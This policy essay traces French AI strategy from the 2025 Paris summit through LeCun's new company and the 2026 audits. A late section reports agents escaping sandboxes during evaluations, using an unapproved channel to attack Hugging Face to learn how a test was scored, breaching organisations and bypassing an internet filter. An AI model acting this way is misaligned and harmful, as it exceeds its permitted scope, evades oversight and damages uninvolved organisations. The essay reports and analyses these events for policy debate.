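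The experts also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may impose unnecessary measures, but if they wait, a new ability may appear suddenly and leave them unprepared. This is close to the old argument between LeCun and Bengio over who has the burden of proof, but it does not depend on either side being right about the technology.

Bengio's report was on the summit's programme under trust in AI, one of five themes. Safety therefore had a definite place in Paris, but only as part of that theme, whereas it had been almost the whole subject at Bletchley. Both Bengio's report and the French Commission's were officially commissioned, but the Commission's had more support among the French organisers. The person in charge of the summit had co-chaired the Commission, while Bengio had collected his evidence at another government's request.

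### The declaration and the two refusals

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Macron chaired it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. About 60 countries, including India and China, signed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). They wanted to make AI widely accessible, reduce the gap between rich and poor countries, protect the environment, prevent a few companies from dominating the market, and improve AI's effects on jobs.

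The signatories addressed safety mostly by referring to earlier summits. In passages quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects statements about AI, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Their own "solutions" focused on open models that complied with each country's rules. They did not take up the stronger measures, such as legally binding commitments, that participants at Bletchley had left for later summits.

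The United States and Britain did not sign, although both had signed the Bletchley declaration. The British government thought the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, gave the best indication of his government's reasons in his speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned other countries against working on AI with authoritarian regimes, which most listeners took to mean China, one of the signatories.

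Britain thought the declaration did too little, while the United States, judging by Vance's speech, thought it pointed towards too much regulation. The American objection seemed out of proportion because the declaration imposed no rules, though Vance may have been addressing the European Union's AI Act as much as the declaration. The British objection was more specific. Britain's priorities were also changing, and three days after the summit its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

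Pouget had predicted in July 2024 that France would move the discussion from extreme risks towards openness and innovation, and that many countries would like the change because they mainly feared missing out on AI. He seems to have been right about those countries, given the number of signatories. He also warned that France might antagonise allies if it retreated from earlier agreements on risk. Britain's refusal to sign partly supports this, although Britain complained about national security and governance, not extinction.

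He did not foresee the change in American policy. In July 2024 it seemed that France would have to resist American and British attempts to treat AI mainly as a security problem. By February 2025 the United States had a new government that was more hostile to regulation than France was. French diplomats had spent months preparing an alternative to the American emphasis on safety, which the new government had largely abandoned.

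### Critics and defenders

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thought governments needed to act more urgently because extremely capable AI might arrive within a few years. Bengio also said the summit had missed its chance, because the science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously. Russell thought the summit's inattention to safety was negligent. Max Tegmark and David Leslie, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, were disappointed too.

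These critics were right that the declaration added no new safety commitments, though some had interests of their own. Amodei ran a company that sold closed models and presented itself as unusually careful about safety, and Bengio had chaired the report he wanted leaders to act on. The organisers could reply that companies had just published the frameworks promised in Seoul, and that other subjects deserved attention too. Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, for example, used the summit to warn that AI could become another cause of inequality.

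The journalist Kevin Roose was most surprised that policymakers in Paris did not seem to grasp how soon powerful AI might arrive. The Commission's report had a similar weakness, since it forecast smarter machines but did not consider that forecast when judging the threat to humanity. A government that does not connect the two will naturally think it can leave safety for the next summit.

Chappaz defended the summit before the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee in March 2025, calling it an immense success and a moment of collective pride. She stressed that France had invited countries from all over the world, not only those that develop AI models, because a technology with such large effects should not be left to a few big companies. She said its development had to benefit countries without AI companies too. She wanted to win Britain over and pointed out that it had actively helped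 prepare the summit.

Her argument for broad participation is good. A disaster with an advanced model would also harm countries without a large AI industry, so even someone who cared only about catastrophic risk should want them to take part. But broad participation usually makes it harder to agree on anything specific, and the organisers did not use these countries' presence to discuss what they would want from the laboratories in an emergency.

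She also said the goal had been to build real global governance of AI. The summit fell well short of that goal. It produced a fund, a coalition and a statement of principles, and the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, refused to sign even the statement.

### How much of this came from the Commission

The Commission's influence was strongest where a member could bring an idea from the report to the summit. Tisné did this for the public-interest fund. Bouverot probably did it for the general programme, since she had approved a set of priorities for the summit and then spent nearly a year organising it. The summit declaration does not cite the report, but this is weak evidence against the report's influence, because international declarations rarely credit one country's advisers.

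French officials gave Macron the credit. Business France described a national strategy that the president had driven since 2017, and Chappaz told deputies that France's strategy dated from 2018, not from the summit. The history largely supports them on open models, which Macron had promoted for years, though ministers have every reason to praise the president. He had also brought experts to Paris in 2019 for a Global Forum on AI for Humanity. The declaration's phrase "People and the Planet" also comes from his earlier diplomacy. The signatories referred to the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a development finance initiative he had launched in June 2023, before the Commission existed.

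French economic interests explain much of the rest. France wanted foreign investors to build data centres, so it was unlikely to devote a two-day summit to existential risk. Macron used the summit to call for simpler European rules and to say that Europe needed to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Mistral's success gave him a further reason to stress innovation. This explanation is largely compatible with the Commission's influence, because the Commission also wanted to make France more competitive and recommended many things Macron already wanted to do.

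India's influence probably shows more in the declaration than in the themes. Modi wanted to "democratise technology" and make sure poorer countries had access to it, and the signatories put reducing digital divides near the start of their text. The Commission's 1% pledge had a similar aim. But the pledge would presumably have appeared among the announcements if India or the other developing countries had made it a condition of their support.

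The new American government can't have determined the programme, because Donald Trump took office only three weeks before the summit and the contact groups had been working since the previous summer. It could have affected the declaration, and it made a binding agreement with the United States practically impossible. It is a less convincing explanation for why no World AI Organization was founded. A new treaty body needs years of preparation, and there is no public sign that French diplomats were negotiating one with other countries long before Trump's election, as they would have been if France had still wanted to found one in February 2025.

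It seems more likely that the French government never fully adopted the proposal. A world regulator would have tested France's willingness to give up control and been hard to reconcile with the speeches about simpler rules and faster investment. The public-interest fund cost less, could start at once, and did not require any country to accept an outside authority. The table shows that France likewise took up the Commission's proposals for money, openness and cooperation when others would help to pay, but did not take up those that would have imposed obligations on states or companies.

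The best-documented links between the report and the summit are Bouverot and Tisné, not LeCun. His views suited the summit's priorities, especially on open models, but Bouverot and Macron already favoured those priorities. OPECST's use of LeCun's name suggests that his arguments about extinction may have made French politicians more comfortable with giving safety a small place. None of the evidence shows that he asked for this, or that Macron would otherwise have given safety more time.

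## LeCun and French AI policy after the summit, 2025 to 2026

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company in Paris to build the alternative to language models he had proposed. France began the third phase of its AI strategy with far less public money than the Commission had wanted. In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to American laboratories broke into other organisations' computers, so the long-running dispute about control of AI now involved real cases.

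### Why LeCun left Meta

LeCun explained his departure from Meta on 17 June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. His new company grew out of a project at Meta's research laboratory that Mark Zuckerberg had supported, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Meta then focused on catching up with competitors. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* adds that in 2025 Zuckerberg created a new unit to link the laboratory's researchers with the team behind the Llama models, which drew the researchers into short-term work. There was also talk of restricting what they could publish. LeCun said he had left on good terms.

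He also described how Meta decided to release Llama 2 openly. Its leaders debated the question every week, and LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued strongly for release until Zuckerberg agreed. The model came out in July 2023, two months before LeCun joined the Commission. He had already won much the same argument inside Meta that the Commission would make in its chapter on open models. His convictions are hard to separate from Meta's interests at the time, because he had helped decide what those interests were.

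By June 2026 Meta had become more closed and the leading open models came from China, but LeCun still argued for openness, which suggests that his convictions were real.

### AMI Labs

The new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Observer called it the largest seed round (first major fundraising) ever by a European start-up. The investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a former head of engineering at Meta's research laboratory, runs the company. Its first partner is Nabla, a healthcare AI company that LeBrun co-founded.

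AMI Labs plans to do research first and work with commercial partners later, in fields such as robotics and industrial automation. It aims to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, plan, and stay "controllable and safe", according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde*.

The work builds on a design called JEPA, or Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Suppose x is a short video and y is what happens next. A generative model tries to produce y itself, in full detail. In JEPA, one network, E, turns each video into a compact description, and another, P, predicts the next description from the current one. Training reduces

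distance between P(E(x)) and E(y)

If a glass rolls off a table, a generative model has to generate every splinter, although nobody could predict where each will land, while JEPA only has to predict that the glass will break. Training must also prevent E from giving every video the same description, because the predictions would then always be correct but would contain no information about the video.

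The guardrails in LeCun's safety design can only respond to what this description includes. If E has learned to discard small details at the edge of the picture, and one of them is a child's hand, the robot will classify the plan as safe. Leaving out detail makes prediction easier, but someone has to make sure the system keeps whatever matters for safety.

LeCun's commercial interests have changed too. While he served on the Commission, he worked for a company that released large language models and benefited from light rules for them. He now leads a company that benefits if investors conclude that language models are reaching their limits. It also promises controllable systems, so it would gain if customers decided that competitors' systems were hard to control.

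LeCun already held his views on language models when Meta was paying him and building such models, so his new interest can't explain them. But he can no longer claim to be criticising the industry against his own interest. Public money could also matter to him, since France wants to support its own AI companies. Although its best-known investors are American, AMI Labs gives France a second prominent AI company alongside Mistral.

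### What LeCun has repeated and what he has changed

LeCun's opinion of language models has hardly changed. In December 2025 he called the idea of reaching superintelligence just by training them complete nonsense, according to Agenda Digitale's *AMI Labs*. In July 2026 he was still calling them a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He said at VivaTech that they were useful, and superhuman at translation and some coding. Observer also reports a small concession, that building better ones could be one way forward, though a slow one. But French Tech Journal quotes him as saying in the same conversation that there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them.

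Techniques de l'Ingénieur noted that AMI Labs presents world models as complementary to language models, whereas LeCun had previously stressed the limits of language models. The company has good reason to be diplomatic, because it needs partners and they already use language models.

LeCun is making the same political argument as before, and he is now promoting Project Tapestry, which would use federated learning to build an open model for many countries. Each participant would train the model on its own data and share only the resulting changes to the model, so a country could contribute without handing over its archives. LeCun compares AI assistants to newspapers because each has its biases and people need a variety of them. His argument is close to the Commission's hopes for open models and cultural diversity.

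LeCun has become harsher about people who want to restrict AI. At VivaTech he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal. He said that anyone who blocked language models because they seemed dangerous was behaving like a "medieval obscurantist", and compared such people to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he also used the word "medieval" when the United States blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. Both models are closed and he dislikes Anthropic, so in this case he was objecting on principle.

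LeCun describes language models as systems that pass on knowledge. The printing press is a good comparison for such systems but a poor one for an agent that can act on a computer network, because a book cannot act. He also pointed out that email brought spam and scams, which people then fixed. They tolerated many failures in the process, which would not be possible with some dangers.

LeCun's language in 2026 sounds more absolute than his 2023 Senate testimony, but his position may not have changed, because he also told his audience at VivaTech "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no". He did not explain what he would do when the knowledge itself is dangerous.

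LeCun was harshest in an interview with Forlini (2026), published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also criticized effective altruism, a philosophical movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose followers consider AI a grave danger. He called it "super toxic" and said that paranoia led its followers in AI laboratories to make poor decisions. He called Dario Amodei of Anthropic "completely deluded". Amodei denies belonging to the movement, but LeCun pointed to his family ties with one of its leading figures.

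Where people got an idea doesn't show whether it is true, and Hinton and Bengio did not need effective altruism to reach their conclusions. LeCun's accusations are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 he suspected company founders of spreading fear to gain control of the technology. Now he says their warnings are the "worst marketing campaign" imaginable and damage the whole industry. A company could still hope that regulation would hurt its open competitors more than bad publicity hurt its own sales. But if Amodei really is deluded, he means what he says, and LeCun's charge of cynicism does not apply to him.

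### The third phase of the French strategy

The French government launched the third phase of its AI strategy on 6 February 2025, just before the summit. Its four priorities were computing power and other critical parts of the industry, talent, wider use of AI, and trustworthy AI. In July the government added a plan called "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), which aims for all large French companies, 80% of small and medium-sized ones and half of the very smallest to use AI by 2030. *Osez l'IA* explained that many companies did not see what AI could do for them or where to start.

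*La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle*, an audit published by the Cour des comptes in November 2025, is the most thorough account of how the strategy has worked. The auditors found that France had more than 1,000 AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021, and had risen from 13th to 5th place in an international index of AI in one year. They also considered the Paris summit a success.

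The auditors were much more critical of how the state had managed its money. The second phase, from 2023 to 2025, had a budget of €1.1 billion, a third less than first announced, and by the end of June 2025 the state had spent only 35% of it, or about €385 million. Although the stakes had never been higher, the auditors judged the amounts announced for the third phase to be "well below" the earlier ones.

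The table compares some of the Commission's requests with what the auditors found. The periods and categories don't match exactly, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Purpose | The Commission's request over five years | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €7.7 billion | €25 million for new chip designs and related software |
| Public services | €5.5 billion | No money in the strategy from 2023 |
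| AI companies | A new €10 billion fund, €3 billion of it public | The state rejected the fund but planned €10 billion of support through its investment bank by 2029 |
| Secondary and higher education | €1.2 billion | A later official review wanted €300–500 million for higher education, with no budget for it |

The support for companies is the clear exception. The auditors also named five smaller programmes in the third phase, including the one for chips. These total €335 million, but €210 million of that was already in earlier plans.

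The auditors' figures also help explain why the strategy can look larger than it is. In *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), published by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, the government claimed to have invested more than €2.5 billion since 2018. The state had committed just under €1.3 billion in the first phase, and adding its second-phase spending up to June 2025 gives about €1.7 billion. The government may have counted money it had only planned to spend. A later report by the Sénat, parliament's upper house, puts the cost of the strategy at €2.4 billion, less than half of what the Commission wanted for a single year. Antoine Valentin, a deputy, raised the gap between the announcements and the audit in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the AI minister.

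The problem predates the Commission. The auditors estimated that about a third of the recommendations in Villani's 2018 report had still largely not been acted on seven years later. The state had also started the third phase of its AI strategy without properly evaluating the first two. The auditors recommended a general secretariat for AI that would report directly to the prime minister and control the budget. It would replace the weak national coordinator that members of parliament had complained about in 2024.

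This makes it harder to blame the Commission's membership for what France did about extreme risk. A commission that included Bengio might have asked for a large safety budget, but the French state didn't even find money for most of the industrial projects it wanted.

### INESIA and the capacity to test models

The Commission had said it was essential that France be able to evaluate the most advanced systems. In January 2025, France created an institute, INESIA, to do this. It brings together the cybersecurity agency, the national testing laboratory (LNE), the national research institute for computer science (Inria), and PEReN, a team of government data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms.

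INESIA is led by the general secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for business, so it is supposed to serve both security and industry. At the launch, Clara Chappaz said it would help people understand models, build trust and use AI with confidence, as quoted by InDiplomacy. The two aims would conflict, at least in the short term, if a test showed that a popular French model was dangerous. INESIA has no power of its own to keep a model off the market.

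Its members have experience testing AI. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in over 15 years, covering language, images and robotics. France also takes part in European facilities for testing AI in healthcare, farming, cities and manufacturing. Most of this work tests products, and a good record with medical images is little evidence that a laboratory can find out whether a general-purpose model would deceive its testers.

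INESIA represents France in the international network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. According to the Cour des comptes, France was the only EU country in the network. But ten months after INESIA's launch, the auditors still listed it among the initiatives the government needed to put into practice. Its budget is unclear, so it can't be compared with the €15 million the Commission had wanted for evaluation.

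### Whether France still considers the risk hypothetical

It is unclear whether the French government still shares the Commission's view that existential threats are hypothetical and may never materialise. Its plans since the summit have focused on investment, adoption and trust. In 2025 it turned the Conseil national du numérique into a council for AI and digital affairs. The council promises to balance opportunities and risks, which is compatible with almost any view about extinction.

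Officials take catastrophic misuse more seriously. The auditors listed disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and the making of new nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons among the harmful uses of AI that France has to fight. They presented this as a task for the security services, not as a reason for alarm, but their list is less reassuring than the Commission's remark that a model seemed no more useful than a search engine to someone making a biological weapon.

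The auditors gave less attention to loss of control. They wanted researchers to anticipate "agentification", by which they meant an AI system's ability to pursue a precise goal with limited supervision, and described it as a technological breakthrough that France should be ready for. They did not discuss what might happen if an agent chose a harmful way to reach its goal, which became a practical question within a year.

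The subject is more visible outside government. In June 2026 the Institut Jacques Delors, a Paris think tank, published Barichella's *Révolution des technologies de l’intelligence artificielle à l’horizon 2035* (2026), a study on regulating AI and setting limits to keep humans in control. The title of its summary goes a little further and refers to *regaining* control.

LeCun's technical ideas have become familiar in parliament. At a hearing of its technology office in April 2026, the opening speaker said that members needed to understand how world models would overtake, or even replace, large language models (official record of the Assemblée nationale). The speaker spoke as if this would happen, but it is still unproven, and LeCun's company has barely begun to test it.

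India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and France held the G7 presidency that year. Both gave French leaders a chance to return to questions left open at Bletchley, such as binding commitments for developers. It is unclear how much they used that chance.

### Agents outside their limits

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company founded by French entrepreneurs that hosts many of the world's open models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work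 out how the evaluation was scored.

In another case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got round a filter on its internet access during training, and the company paused much of its work with its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

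LeCun told Forlini he had "zero concerns" about these incidents. He thought the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. He also thought that many laboratories did not understand cybersecurity and that such incidents were entirely preventable. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

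Much of this is right. People configured the tests badly, and better isolation would probably have prevented the damage. Saying that an agent "went rogue" can also make a company's negligence sound like an act of nature. METR's account doesn't suggest that the agents hated anyone or wanted to rule.

But Bengio's argument about instrumental goals never depended on that, and agents that attack a company to learn how a test is scored fit it quite well. LeCun is right that the agents were pursuing an assigned task, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The dispute about control is largely about this difference between the task agents are given and what they do to complete it.

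The incidents also weaken one of LeCun's reassurances. In 2023 he expected researchers to develop AI safely by running early systems in closed environments where they could switch them off. In 2026 he said that some leading laboratories had failed to build environments that stayed closed. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made much the same criticism of the laboratories' security, but gave it as one of the main reasons why AI might cause "great harm to the world". The two disagreed about whether the laboratories would fix the problem before the systems became much more dangerous.

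One test result is hard to explain by leaky sandboxes alone. Britain's AI Security Institute ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with the company's cybersecurity filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A stronger sandbox would limit the damage from such attacks, but it wouldn't make the model less likely to attempt them. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and a model without its filters may behave worse than the one customers use.

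LeCun blamed the sandboxes, although blaming the language models the agents ran on would have helped him promote his company, AMI Labs, which promises something more controllable. This suggests that he wasn't just saying whatever would help him sell an alternative. But it leaves a gap in his position, because he had called language models intrinsically unsafe in 2023, and if they are, better sandboxes are only part of the answer.

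The agents broke into computers during tests, and people found out and stepped in. These incidents are evidence about whether capable agents stay within the limits people set. Before 2026 sceptics could treat that as a question about future machines, but it now has to be answered for current ones. The incidents don't show that AI is likely to cause human extinction. An existential catastrophe would require systems that could keep acting against human wishes, survive attempts to shut them down and do harm on an enormous scale, and the incidents bear on only the first of these.

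### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed controlling and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

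LeCun's interview with Forlini appeared less than three weeks later. He said Amodei and Altman were being "incredibly destructive" by terrifying the public with claims that AI could kill everyone. He might also see coordination between a few leading laboratories as the concentration of power he has always feared. Even people who accept the danger should answer that objection, since companies that agree to slow down together could also agree to keep others out.

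The French government's position on these proposals is unclear, but the Commission's report gives some indication of how they might fit French policy. Independent evaluation is the easiest to accept, because the Commission wanted outsiders to inspect advanced systems and INESIA could in principle provide some of the inspectors. An agreement between companies would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for stronger competition policy unless governments supervised it. Global cooperation would need an institution with the authority to check on companies and countries, and the Commission intended its World AI Organization to set the standards for such checks.
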